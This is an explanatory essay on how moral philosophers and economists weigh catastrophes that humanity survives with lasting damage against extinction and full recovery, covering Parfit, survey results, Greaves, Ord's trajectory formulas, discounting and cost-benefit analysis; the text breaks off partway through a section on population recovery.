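# Weighing Catastrophes That Leave Lasting Damage against Extinction and Full Recovery

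## What does it mean for a catastrophe to be survived but leave lasting damage?

A catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, is survived if human beings still exist afterward. The world might recover so well that a thousand years later nothing is worse for it, or it might stay poorer, emptier or worse governed in every later century than it would otherwise have been. Moral philosophers and some economists try to say how bad such lasting damage is by placing it on a scale from full recovery to human extinction. A convenient measure is the share of future value lost, which runs from 0% for no lasting loss to 100% for extinction. "Value" means whatever makes the future worth having, which in most of this literature is chiefly how many people will live and how well their lives will go.

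### Three outcomes compared

Much of the discussion starts from the last pages of *Reasons and Persons*, where the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He assumed that each outcome was worse than the one before and asked which difference was greater. He believed most people would pick the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the 99% war and extinction was very much greater.

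His reason is that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history were a day, only a fraction of a second would have passed, and extinction would destroy the rest. Parfit expected two otherwise very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would count all the happiness that never comes about. Other people care little for sums and a great deal for science, art and progress towards a just world. They would regret losing the highest achievements, which would lie in centuries to come. In an article published after his death, Parfit (2017) also rejected the principle that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one. On that principle, a generation that ended human history by choosing to have no children would do nothing wrong, which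 he thought deeply mistaken.

Parfit's argument assumes that the survivors of the 99% war, about 80 million people at today's population, would rebuild. He treats the war as leaving the billion years open but never argues for this. Write P for the value of the future after peace and W for its value after the 99% war, and set extinction at zero. The step from peace to the 99% war is then P − W, and the step from the 99% war to extinction is W. The second step is larger, as Parfit claims, if W > P/2, meaning that the survivors' future is worth more than half of what peace would have brought. It is "very much greater" only if their future is worth nearly as much as the one after peace. Suppose the future after peace is worth 100. If the survivors' descendants permanently lose 10% of that value, the two steps are 10 and 90. If they lose 60%, the steps are 60 and 40, and the popular answer that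 the first step is larger is correct, though for a reason that has little to do with the war's death toll. Whether so small a population would recover is an empirical question.

### How people judge the comparison

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested the guess about what most people think. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99% of humanity to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which of the two differences was greater.

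In a British sample, 213 of the 257 people who saw the plain question gave the expected ranking, and 50 of those 213 judged the step to extinction to be the greater one. The figure was 27 of 144 in an American sample and 24 of 65 among Oxford students. Other participants saw altered versions of the question. In one the victims were zebras, in another people became sterile instead of dying, and a third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the most hopeful version, humanity would have a very long future, better than today in every way, if it survived. The researchers also asked the plain and hopeful versions of people who named existential risk reduction as their most important cause.

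| Version of the question | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good long future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The table shows the share of people, among those who gave the expected ranking, who thought the step to extinction was greater. The full samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 students and 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk. The last column deserves caution because its plain-question figure comes from 28 people whom the researchers found through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups. In the American sample, the rise in the sterility version fell just short of statistical significance.

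Schubert and colleagues explain the low figures by suggesting that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term unless something prompts them to consider it. They add that participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to agree with Parfit, which could mean that careful thought leads to his view. But the plain question can't rule out another explanation. Respondents who suspect that the death of 80% of humanity would permanently damage the world have a sound reason to see a greater difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction than between near-extinction and extinction. The altered versions removed that suspicion. The long-term reminder mentioned the possibility of recovery, and in the hopeful version humanity "eventually recovers to its original size" before the happy future begins. Part of the rise from 23% to 77% may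 therefore come from the promise of recovery. No version described survivors who rebuild a worse world, so we don't know how the public would judge that case.

Not everyone agrees that extinction is the worst outcome. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 66% to 70% of people in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, while 21% to 27% thought it would be neither good nor bad. Some philosophers have similar doubts, as Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Their reasons include the view that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, the view that relieving suffering matters far more than adding happiness, and concern about what humans do to other animals. People with these doubts may still regard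 a permanent worldwide tyranny as among the worst disasters, but they would need a benchmark other than extinction. On some of their views, a catastrophe that humanity survives could be worse than extinction.

### From full recovery to extinction

The 99% war could lead to very different futures, and the score depends on which of them follows.

Full recovery means the world returns to the course it would have taken, with at most a delay. In the experiments' hopeful version, for example, four-fifths of humanity die, but the population grows back and the good future still arrives. Even a thousand-year delay is a millionth of Parfit's billion years, so the share of future value lost is close to 0%. That share measures lasting damage, so it barely reflects the billions of deaths and should not be used to judge the whole event.

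The world might instead recover, but on a worse course. Suppose that population and industry return after a nuclear war, but the state that organises the rebuilding writes a constitution that denies political rights to a tenth of humanity and lasts as long as civilisation does. If exclusion makes those lives a fifth less good and changes nothing else, the future loses 2% of its value, assuming for simplicity that this value is the sum of how well lives go.

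Permanent collapse is far more severe. In Greaves's example, a nuclear war or a pandemic leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, and advanced technological civilisation never re-emerges. Humanity might survive as long as it otherwise would have, but it would lose most of what its future could have held.

Greaves notes that humanity must end at some point, if only through the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction is a catastrophe. The disappearance of *Homo sapiens* also need not be a catastrophe if equally intelligent and sentient successors replace it, or if our descendants live well on other planets. She suggests that the best definition of the catastrophe along these lines is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

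An existential catastrophe is a broader notion than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, if such life survives, "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Permanent collapse fits the second description, but the 2% loss does not. Lock-in, a related term, means entering a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. That state may be bad, like the discriminatory constitution above or a tyranny that nobody can overthrow, or good, like a just and stable world order.

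### Trajectories

The vocabulary for lasting changes of every size comes from Beckstead's (2013) doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Beckstead argued that the general trajectory along which our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years matters most. He described a trajectory as a rough summary of how the future unfolds, and suggested picturing a set of graphs that each plot a different quantity over time, such as wealth, technology, happiness, or how well things are going overall. The last graph is enough for scoring catastrophes. It shows humanity's value over time, and the area under the curve is the total value of the future.

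Beckstead used the curve to separate effects that people often confuse. If someone cures a child's blindness, the child has a better life. The cure may also speed up the world's development along the same curve very slightly, since the child grows up to be more productive. A trajectory change alters the curve itself. Beckstead thinks the rise of Christianity and the drafting of the US Constitution were probably trajectory changes, since other people in other circumstances would have produced something different, and the results have been hard to undo. Thomas Edison's light bulb was not one, because someone else would soon have invented it. Social scientists call this kind of lasting effect path dependence. Their stock example is the QWERTY keyboard, which survives because so many people have learned it, though Beckstead had in mind effects that last much longer.

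Beckstead also gave a reason for putting such changes on the same footing as extinction. An x% risk of extinction reduces the expected value of the future by x%. A generation that grows up with slightly better moral values might also raise the value of the whole future by some small fraction, and the two fractions are comparable. He counts preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change. Later writers often reserve the term for changes that fall short of existential catastrophe, which is the more useful sense for comparing the two.

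These later writers apply the term only to changes whose effects last extremely long, that would not have happened anyway, and that matter morally. A famine whose consequences fade within two centuries fails the first condition, however terrible it is. A war that brings on a dictatorship thirty years before the same dictatorship would have arisen in peacetime fails the second. A keyboard layout fails the third because it matters too little morally.

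The requirement that effects last is the hardest to meet because, as Beckstead argues, people in the future could usually fix any future problem that we could fix now. He names two exceptions. Values may shift so that later people no longer see a problem, or a standard may become so entrenched that replacing it is no longer worthwhile. A catastrophe that leaves lasting damage without wrecking civilisation would presumably have to cause one of these changes or destroy something irreplaceable.

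### The border with existential catastrophe

"Drastic" and "permanent", the two words that carry the weight in Bostrom's definition, are both hard to apply. Greaves makes the difficulty precise. The definition she leans towards uses expected value, the average value of all the ways the future might go, weighted by their probabilities. Let E be the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) its expected value if event C happens, and E(X) its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and without pain. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

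E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is some large fraction. The difference E − E(X) is what she means by the value of humanity's future, so the formula needs no natural zero for value. Dividing both sides by that difference shows that the test is whether the expected share of future value lost exceeds α.

The concept does not determine the value of α. Greaves suggests that 90% would do and that 50% would also be reasonable, and she considers this vagueness appropriate to a vague idea. One of her examples is extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any nearer. If value is proportional to population, a 95% reduction is an existential catastrophe on either threshold, and a 5% reduction is a trajectory change on both. A 60% reduction is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but a trajectory change if α is 90%.

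Whether damage is permanent is also a matter of probability. Greaves imagines a global totalitarian regime, secure except for a chance of about 1% that someone overthrows it. If humanity's "potential" meant the best future still open to it, the takeover would have destroyed nothing, because the best future is still possible. She concludes that potential must mean expected value. If a future under the regime is worth 5% of what people had expected and an overthrow would restore the rest, the expected loss is about 94% with a 1% chance of escape and about two-thirds with a 30% chance. The smaller loss counts as an existential catastrophe at α = 50% but not at α = 90%. If the overthrow then happens within a few generations, the same takeover will look in hindsight like a survived catastrophe with full recovery. Greaves would call this an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe",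 a term that the philosophers Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad.

People living through such an event might not know whether the damage is permanent. In another of Greaves's cases, "Secret lock-in", powerful AI makes a dictatorship's control permanent, but only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else rationally hopes for liberation. If they learn the truth, the expected value of the future, calculated in the ordinary way by treating the discovery as evidence, falls sharply. The discovery then counts as the existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this odd, since the discovery caused none of the loss. She prefers to ask what difference an event would make if it happened, holding fixed whatever it cannot affect. By that method, the catastrophe is the takeover.

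An enormous loss can also be temporary. Greaves describes a sadist who creates more people in unrelieved torment this century than Greaves expects to live after 2200. The sadist dies, the victims leave no descendants, and the world returns to normal. The drop in expected value could equal that of extinction, yet no later century is any worse. Greaves admits that the case is unrealistic and uses it to show why one might add a permanence condition, which would limit the term to events that lower the value of the whole future.

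Where the border is placed matters in practice because Bostrom's rule of thumb for altruists, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK" outcome, meaning any outcome without existential catastrophe. If α is 50% or 90%, a permanent loss of 45% of the future's potential value would count as OK. Scoring the loss as a percentage requires no border, and Ord's formulas are one way to calculate that score.

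## How can a lasting loss and extinction be put on one scale?

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, turns Beckstead's picture of the future as a curve into something one can calculate with. Time runs along the horizontal axis, with the present at t = 0. The height of the curve, v(t), is what Ord calls humanity's instantaneous value, which is roughly the value humanity produces per year at time t. The curve stops at τ (the Greek letter tau), when humanity's future ends, so τ is also the length of that future. The total value of the future, V, is the area under the curve:

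V = ∫ v(t) dt from 0 to τ = v̄ × τ

Here v̄ is the average height of the curve between now and the end.

The height represents different things under different theories of value. A classical utilitarian would plot total happiness minus total suffering at each time. Someone else could also subtract for inequality, or add for art, knowledge or the natural world. Ord requires only that value be roughly quantitative and that each part of it belong to a particular time, so that one can add the parts up.

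Parfit stressed the future's length, but the curve might also rise far above today's level if later societies are happier and fairer, or spread over many more planets. The future's value depends on its length multiplied by the curve's height, and Ord thinks each factor might make the future a billion times more valuable than the present century. A harm that grows with both factors will therefore be far larger than one that grows with neither, even if the two look similar when they happen.

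### Four ways to damage the future

Ord works out four idealised changes, mostly in their beneficial versions, and each has a harmful counterpart. A *delay* shifts the curve to the right. The world stays at today's level, v(0), for d years, and then everything happens as it would have, but d years late. If humanity's end has a fixed date, the last d years of the original course never happen, so the delay replaces d years at the final level, v(τ), with d years at today's level.

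A *slow-down* stretches the curve. Suppose everything takes 1% longer from now on, so that the achievements of the next 100 years take 101 and those of the next 1,000 take 1,010. The stretching factor, s, is then 1.01. If the end date is fixed, humanity spends longer on the earlier parts of its original course and never reaches the last part. The harm depends on how much better that last part would have been than the average of the whole course.

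The other two changes move the curve downwards. A *loss*, in Ord's narrow sense, reduces the value of every later year by the same amount. It is called a "fixed loss" here to distinguish it from losses in general. Ord suggests that saving a species or a work of art from permanent destruction can be a gain if the value of such things is proportional to how long they last. Its destruction would then be a fixed loss. A *diminution* reduces the value of every later year by the same proportion. The discriminatory constitution, which took 2% off the future's value, is an example.

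| Harm | Value lost, if the end date is fixed | Share of future value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of d years | (v(τ) − v(0)) × d | (v(τ) − v(0)) / v̄ × d / τ |
| Slow-down by a factor s | (v(τ) − v̄) × (s − 1) × τ | (v(τ) − v̄) / v̄ × (s − 1) |
| Fixed loss of k a year | k × τ | k / v̄ |
| Diminution by a proportion m | m × v̄ × τ | m |

The formulas for delay and slow-down are approximations for small changes. The last column divides the value lost by V.

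A delay removes the same number of years whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, so the share of the future lost shrinks as the future gets longer. A slow-down removes a fixed fraction of the whole future, so the loss grows with the future's length, τ. But it does no harm if the curve is flat, since the missing years were no better than the others. A fixed loss recurs every year, so its total also grows with τ, but it matters less if later centuries are far better than ours. Only a diminution removes the same share whatever the future's length and height, so we can score it without knowing either.

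A real harm can belong in different rows under different moral theories. A permanently smaller population is a diminution if value at each time is proportional to the number of people alive, but it may be no loss if what matters is average wellbeing at each time. A fixed drop in quality of life for everyone on Earth would be a fixed loss if most people eventually lived elsewhere.

The row a catastrophe belongs in also depends on what would have happened anyway. Ord doubts that the agricultural revolution permanently sped up history, because farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world. The first farmers probably only brought it forward. By the same reasoning, a catastrophe that wiped out farming would probably cause a delay rather than a permanent slow-down, if the survivors could reinvent it.

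### When the end date moves

All of this assumes that humanity's end comes at a fixed date, as it would if the sun burned out or an asteroid struck. Humanity might instead end at a certain stage of its development. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) gives the example of a powerful technology that inevitably leads to extinction soon after its discovery. Exhausted resources or accumulated bureaucracy could also end a civilisation at a certain stage.

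If a delay of d years also postpones the end by d years, the world still goes through its whole original course, only later, and gains d extra years at today's level of value. Ord's formula then gives a benefit of v(0) × d instead of a harm. A slow-down also adds value, because humanity spends longer at every stage. On this model, a war that set science back by a century might improve the future by delaying a fatal invention just as long.

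This is no reason to be hopeful about nuclear war. Ord assumes that life in the extra years would be as good as it is now, but life after a nuclear war would be much worse, possibly bad enough to make those years a further harm. The extra century would also expose humanity to another hundred years of risk from pandemics and asteroids. Ord makes the corresponding point that advancing progress might be good after all if it skipped some of the risk. Fixed losses and diminutions raise none of these difficulties, because they don't change when events happen.

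### The exchange rate with extinction

To put extinction on the same scale, let p be the probability that humanity survives the dangers of the near future. If we assume for now that an existential catastrophe would leave a future worth nothing, the expected value of the future is p × V. Changing either p or V by a given proportion changes this product by the same proportion. In Ord's example, someone raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, which multiplies the expected value by 81/80, or 1.0125. Making every later moment 1.25% better would achieve exactly as much, because 0.80 × 1.0125 V = 0.81 V.

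Permanently losing a proportion m of the future's value is as bad as a fall in the probability of survival from p to p × (1 − m). If p is 80%, a 5% loss is equivalent to a fall from 80% to 76%, which adds four percentage points of extinction risk. Beckstead's rule that an x% risk of extinction is as bad as losing x% of the future holds exactly only when survival would otherwise be certain. When survival is already less likely, each extra percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to a larger permanent loss. At a 50% chance of survival, it is equivalent to losing 2% of the future.

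The same scale can include damage that may not happen. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a war that would leave extinction risk unchanged but reduce the value of everything that follows by 5%. The expected loss is 0.5% of the future's value, which is as bad as a 0.4 percentage point increase in extinction risk if the chance of survival is 80%.

Ord assigns zero value to the future after an existential catastrophe, which is a simplification because some of these catastrophes leave people alive in a bad world. He thinks the remaining future could be worth at most about a tenth of V for the catastrophe to still count as existential. If it were worth that much, a percentage point of extra risk would do 10% less harm than the formula gives. Greaves thinks a 50% threshold is also reasonable, and in that case the harm could be as much as 50% less. The conversion is exact for extinction, as long as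 value means humanity's value.

Whether the damage is permanent affects the result more than this simplification does. Ord shares Beckstead's worry that later people would make many improvements anyway, unless some kind of lock-in stops them. By the same reasoning, they would repair many kinds of damage, so the exchange rate applies only to the part of the damage that never fades.

### A million-year example

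Suppose humanity will live for 1,000,000 years with a constant value of 100 units a year, so V is 100 million units. A catastrophe now sets the world back a century and has no other lasting effect. Even if that century is worth nothing, the loss is 10,000 units, or 0.01% of V. If life during the century is worth something, the loss is smaller. If humanity's end also comes a century later, the long-run loss disappears.

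A permanent 5% diminution removes 5 million units, or 5% of the future's value, 500 times as much as the century's delay. A delay would have to last 50,000 years to be as bad. A drop in the chance of survival from 80% to 79% falls between the two, since it lowers the expected value of the future from 80 million units to 79 million, or by 1.25%. A disaster that caused both the century's delay and the 5% diminution would reduce the future's value by 5.0095%, so the delay would add very little to the loss.

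The tiny figure for the delay assumes that value plateaus. Ord suggests that physical limits might make value grow as the cube of time while humanity spreads through space. In that case the final level is four times the average, and a century's delay reduces total value by 0.04%. If value instead grew by 1% a year until the end, a one-year delay would make every later moment about 1% worse, which is a diminution, and a century's delay would reduce the total by about 63%. Ord doubts that intrinsic value could keep growing exponentially for so long.

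Ord analyses small changes to a course that otherwise stays much the same, and leaves large ones for later work. Some of the results also hold for large catastrophes. A 60% diminution removes exactly 60% of the value, and a century's delay can never lose more than the value of a century at the curve's highest level, provided that life in the meantime is not worse than nothing. The approximations for delay and slow-down are less reliable for large changes. If value changes by less than 5% a year, Ord estimates that the delay formula is right to within 5% for shifts of up to a year. For a setback of a thousand years, one would need to know the shape of the curve.

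A large catastrophe also makes it hard to hold everything else constant. A disaster that killed four-fifths of humanity would simultaneously change who governs, which technologies survive and how exposed people are to the next disaster. The formulas can value each of these effects separately, but only after people have estimated them.

### Does value add up over time?

Ord's condition that every part of value has a date rules out some views of what makes a population's history good. It allows the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing. It also allows views on which each extra person alive at the same time adds less value than the one before, and a version of the average view that adds up the average wellbeing at each moment. It excludes the view that ranks histories by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, and any view on which extra people add less value as the number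 who have ever lived grows.

These excluded views still rank outcomes, but the scores change. Suppose past people's wellbeing averaged 40, future people's would average 80, and far more people lie ahead than behind. The average over all of history is then close to 80 if the future goes ahead and 40 if humanity dies out now. A 5% cut in future people's wellbeing lowers the average from about 80 to about 76. That is a tenth of the drop caused by extinction, so the score doubles from 5% to 10%. A permanent 95% fall in population, with wellbeing unchanged, would score close to zero as long as the people still to come vastly outnumbered those of the past, whereas Ord's share of future value lost would be 95% if value is proportional to population.

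Parfit's allies who care most about the highest achievements of science and art raise a related problem. If value depends on the level humanity eventually reaches, rather than how many years it spends there, a ten-thousand-year delay does no harm as long as humanity still reaches that level, but permanent collapse would destroy nearly all the value. Ord can include achievements in v(t) only by assigning each one an amount of value at a particular date.

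One reply is that the area under the curve covers a wide range of theories, and the others can still use the curve, though not its area. Ord also acknowledges that the framework only produces considerations of value. If personal freedoms and rules that nobody may break matter apart from value, they need separate attention. A regime that violates them could be intolerable even if it barely lowered the curve.

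### Discounting

Economists usually reduce the weight of later costs and benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses rates of 2% and 3% a year, while the office that oversees federal regulation asks for 3% and 7%. Ord does not discount value, and much depends on that choice. Here is the million-year plateau again, with and without a discount of 2% a year.

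| Event | No discounting | 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| A century worth nothing, then full recovery | 0.01% | 86% |
| Permanent 5% diminution, starting now | 5% | 5% |
| Survival falls from 80% to 79% | 1.25% | 1.25% |

The diminution and the extinction risk still remove the same shares of total value, because they scale down everything in the future, including the next few years. The delay goes from the least serious event to by far the worst. At a 2% discount rate, the first century holds 86% of all discounted value, and everything after the first thousand years holds less than three billionths. A 5% diminution that began a century from now would remove only 0.7% of discounted value. At this rate, a disaster followed by full recovery can be far worse than permanent damage, and the two outcomes have almost the same value if they diverge only after a few centuries.

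Ord's reply depends on why people discount. Much of the usual case concerns money, since early money can earn interest and people who are richer later get less from each extra dollar. Neither reason applies to v(t), which already measures value itself. Some economists also include a simple preference for getting good things sooner. People do act impatiently about their own affairs, and one meta-analysis of experiments found an average discount rate of about 33% a year. But Ord cites experimental evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefit goes to someone else, such as their children or future generations. He sides with most moral philosophers, and with economists such as Arthur Pigou and Frank Ramsey, in treating people equally whenever they live.

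A better reason to discount future benefits is the risk that nobody will be there to enjoy them. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model this risk by assuming that humanity faces the same probability of extinction, M, every year. For a family line or society that cares about its descendants, the discount rate is approximately M plus the individual death rate minus the birth rate. If births equal deaths, this reduces to M. Individual deaths cancel out because a new person replaces each one who dies, while nobody replaces humanity after extinction.

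Their result can be used to check whether 2% is a believable figure for risk alone. A 2% annual risk of extinction would give humanity a 13% chance of surviving a century. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI to get at least a 17% chance that one of these kills 5 billion or more people in the next century. Even if every such catastrophe caused extinction, a 17% risk over a century would be about 0.19% a year.

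If a risk of 17% per century continued forever, humanity could expect to last only about 540 more years, and a wasted century would reduce the future's expected value by 17%. A catastrophe followed by full recovery scores near zero only if humanity gets through the dangerous period and the risk then falls a long way. Ord prefers to model risk explicitly, with rates that vary over time and depend on what people do, instead of fixing one rate in advance.

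In the same model, a catastrophe can do lasting damage that is easy to miss on a graph of wellbeing. With a constant population and a constant standard of living, the expected value of the future is proportional to 1/M. Suppose a war leaves the survivors as rich and as free as before but more heavily armed and more suspicious, so that M, the annual risk, rises permanently from 0.10% to 0.11%. The future loses 9% of its expected value, although no year in which people are alive is any worse.

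Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who acknowledge a higher risk of extinction become more impatient, so they have less reason to invest in preventing it. This affects the total value of the future but not the exchange rate between a diminution and survival, because V appears on both sides and cancels.

Some economists, such as Tjalling Koopmans, have defended discounting on mathematical grounds, because without it the value of an endless future is infinite, and standard arithmetic can't rank one infinite total above another. Ord avoids the problem by working with futures of finite length and asking what happens as τ grows. He adds that discounting doesn't solve the problem if value can grow exponentially, since a stream that grows by 3% a year still has an infinite total at a 2% discount rate.

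Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, also handles infinite totals directly, using the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite ones of different sizes. The endless sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ... equals an infinite number written ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + ... equals 2ω. A plateau of 100 units a year that never ends is therefore worth 100ω. A lasting 5% loss leaves 95ω, exactly 5% less. If the first century is worthless but later years are unaffected, the total is 100ω − 10,000, which is lower by only an infinitely small share. So the ranking from the million-year example holds without discounting.

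The method doesn't settle every case. For a series such as 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on, the total depends on an arbitrary choice made in constructing the numbers, and there is no fact about whether it is above zero. Ord shows that adding 7 to one term still raises the total by exactly 7, whichever choice one makes. A comparison between two versions of the same future can therefore be sound even when their totals depend on that choice.

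### People who would never have been born

On a person-affecting view, one of the doubts on Greaves's list, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. The simplest version holds that creating happy people has no value in itself, and that extinction is bad because it kills those alive at the time. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an online essay, gives a rough calculation that assumes 7.6 billion people with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years in total.

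The essay then estimates the cost of prevention, assuming a 1% risk of extinction over the century and a programme that would cut it to 0.99% for $1 billion a year. The average cost is about $9,200 for each life-year saved, within a range from $1,500 to $26,000. That compares poorly with the best global health programmes but well with extra healthcare spending in rich countries. The author warns that the result depends heavily on the assumed cost of reducing the risk, which is little more than a guess.

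This view drastically changes how catastrophes compare. On this view, Parfit's 99% war would destroy about 99% of the life-years that extinction would, whether or not the survivors rebuilt. On Ord's scale, the same war scores close to 0% if they recover fully. Someone who holds this view has good reason to give the popular answer to Parfit's question, even if they are sure the survivors would recover.

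Lasting damage creates a further difficulty because changing a society's institutions also changes who is born in it. A new constitution alters where people live and when they meet, so after a few generations the population is made up of different people than it would otherwise have been. People born centuries after a discriminatory constitution is adopted can't say that it made them worse off, since without it they would not have existed. If their lives are worth living, a strict person-affecting view implies that the constitution did not harm them. Parfit rejected the principle behind this conclusion.

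Some looser person-affecting views count everyone who will exist in any case, so a bomb with a thousand-year timer still does harm. A reader of the essay objected that small changes alter the identity of everyone not yet conceived, so such a view would have to compare population sizes or counterparts, meaning whoever occupies the corresponding place in each outcome. The author replied that most people with person-affecting sympathies would rather look for a solution like this than accept that a destructive act becomes harmless if its effects are delayed long enough. They would also want to keep the ordinary belief that climate policy and town planning matter.

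Comparing future people with their counterparts makes lasting damage count again, but it can also make that damage outweigh extinction. Suppose that 10 billion people are alive at any time over the next million years, and that the constitution makes their lives 2% less good on average than their counterparts' lives would have been. That damage is equivalent to losing 200 trillion life-years. Extinction today deprives no future person of anything on this view, so the loss is only about 247 billion life-years, and the survived catastrophe is some 800 times as bad. People who find that result absurd have a reason to give some weight to the existence of future people, which leads back to a scale like Ord's, with extinction near the top.

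### The case from present people's interests

Shulman and Thornley think governments can act on catastrophic risk without settling any of this. They see two flaws in the argument that extinction would be terrible because so many future people would never live. Many citizens don't accept the premise, and the argument would justify extreme sacrifices today for minuscule reductions in the risk of existential catastrophe. No democratic government could sustain such a policy. They propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, the method US agencies use for road safety.

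The calculation begins with the risk to an average American. A 17% chance of global catastrophe in a century, spread evenly, is a 1.85% chance in each decade. A global catastrophe here means one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of under 9 billion. After allowing for people who will die of something else first, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

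Their proposed remedies include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the chance of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. If all of it arrived at the end of the decade, it would still be worth $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today, so their share alone, about $517 billion, exceeds the cost.

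The weak point of the calculation is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a great many worlds that match our evidence about this one and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Nobody has measured this, so it rests on their judgement. With everything else unchanged, though, the package would still break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, or a thirtieth of the decade's risk. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is more likely. With that reduction, a 3% discount rate and the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

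Shulman and Thornley add that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave future generations enormous weight. Most of the best measures against extinction also save many lives soon, and further measures bring steeply diminishing returns because they overlap. Refuges are an exception, since a bunker from which a few thousand people could rebuild civilisation might prevent an existential catastrophe but does little for people alive now. They would fund refuges with money that citizens are willing to pay to uphold their moral commitments. If each American paid $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion.

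Their argument gives governments strong reasons to prevent catastrophes, but almost no way to tell which catastrophe would leave the worse future. Two disasters that each killed 5 billion people this decade would score about the same, even if the world recovered completely from one and fell under a permanent tyranny after the other. The scores would differ only because of the effects on the survivors' own lives and the amount citizens would pay for the sake of later generations.

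The two approaches diverge most on nuclear war. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5% and the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at about 0.1%. Shulman and Thornley conclude that cost-benefit analysts will give nuclear risk a higher priority than people who care mainly about existential risk. They also note in passing that a nuclear war might worsen the societies that go on to shape the future. Under Ord's exchange rate, a 5% chance of a war that permanently reduces the future's value by 2% is an expected loss of 0.1%, about the same as the expected loss from a nuclear existential catastrophe. If the permanent reduction were larger than about 2%, the wars that humanity survives would account for more of the expected long-run damage than those that cause an existential catastrophe.

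## Would population and the economy recover after a catastrophe that killed much of humanity?

A nuclear war could cause a permanent loss simply by leaving fewer people alive in every later century. Parfit's ranking of his three outcomes depends on the assumption that the population would grow back after a war that killed 99% of people.

In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023; published as a book chapter in 2025), Alexandrie and Eden compared the assumption that population would recover after a catastrophe with the models economists use to explain how many children people have. The two economists accept, for the sake of argument, that every good life counts equally whenever it takes place and that most lives lie in the far future. They dispute only the assumption of recovery.

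### The long-term value ratio

Alexandrie and Eden imagine a philanthropist who cares equally about all generations and has a small sum to spend on preventing catastrophes. Governments already spend on the same problem, but they care only about people alive now. Let U be the size of the current population after an event and W the total number of current and future lives, each as a share of what it would have been without the event. Both are 1 if there is no catastrophe and 0 if humanity goes extinct. A plague that kills a quarter of the current population lowers U to 0.75, but W falls to 0.75 only if the population stays a quarter smaller permanently.

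Governments divide a fixed budget among the possible catastrophes. If they spend m on catastrophe i, its probability is Cᵢ(m), and each extra dollar reduces the probability by less than the one before, because the best measures come first. A government that wants to save current lives will move money away from any risk where a dollar saves few of them, until the last dollar saves the same number everywhere. In symbols,

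Cᵢ′ × (Uᵢ − 1) = λ for every catastrophe i,

where Cᵢ′ is the change in probability from one more dollar and λ (lambda) is the same for all catastrophes. The philanthropist's dollar changes the probability by the same amount, but its benefit to her is Cᵢ′ × (Wᵢ − 1), since she counts future lives too. Replacing Cᵢ′ with λ / (Uᵢ − 1) gives

benefit of the philanthropist's dollar = λ × (1 − Wᵢ) / (1 − Uᵢ).

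The long-term value ratio is the percentage of lives lost in the long run divided by the percentage lost in the short run. For extinction, it is 100% divided by 100%, or 1. Because λ is the same everywhere, a philanthropist should prefer to work on catastrophes with higher ratios.

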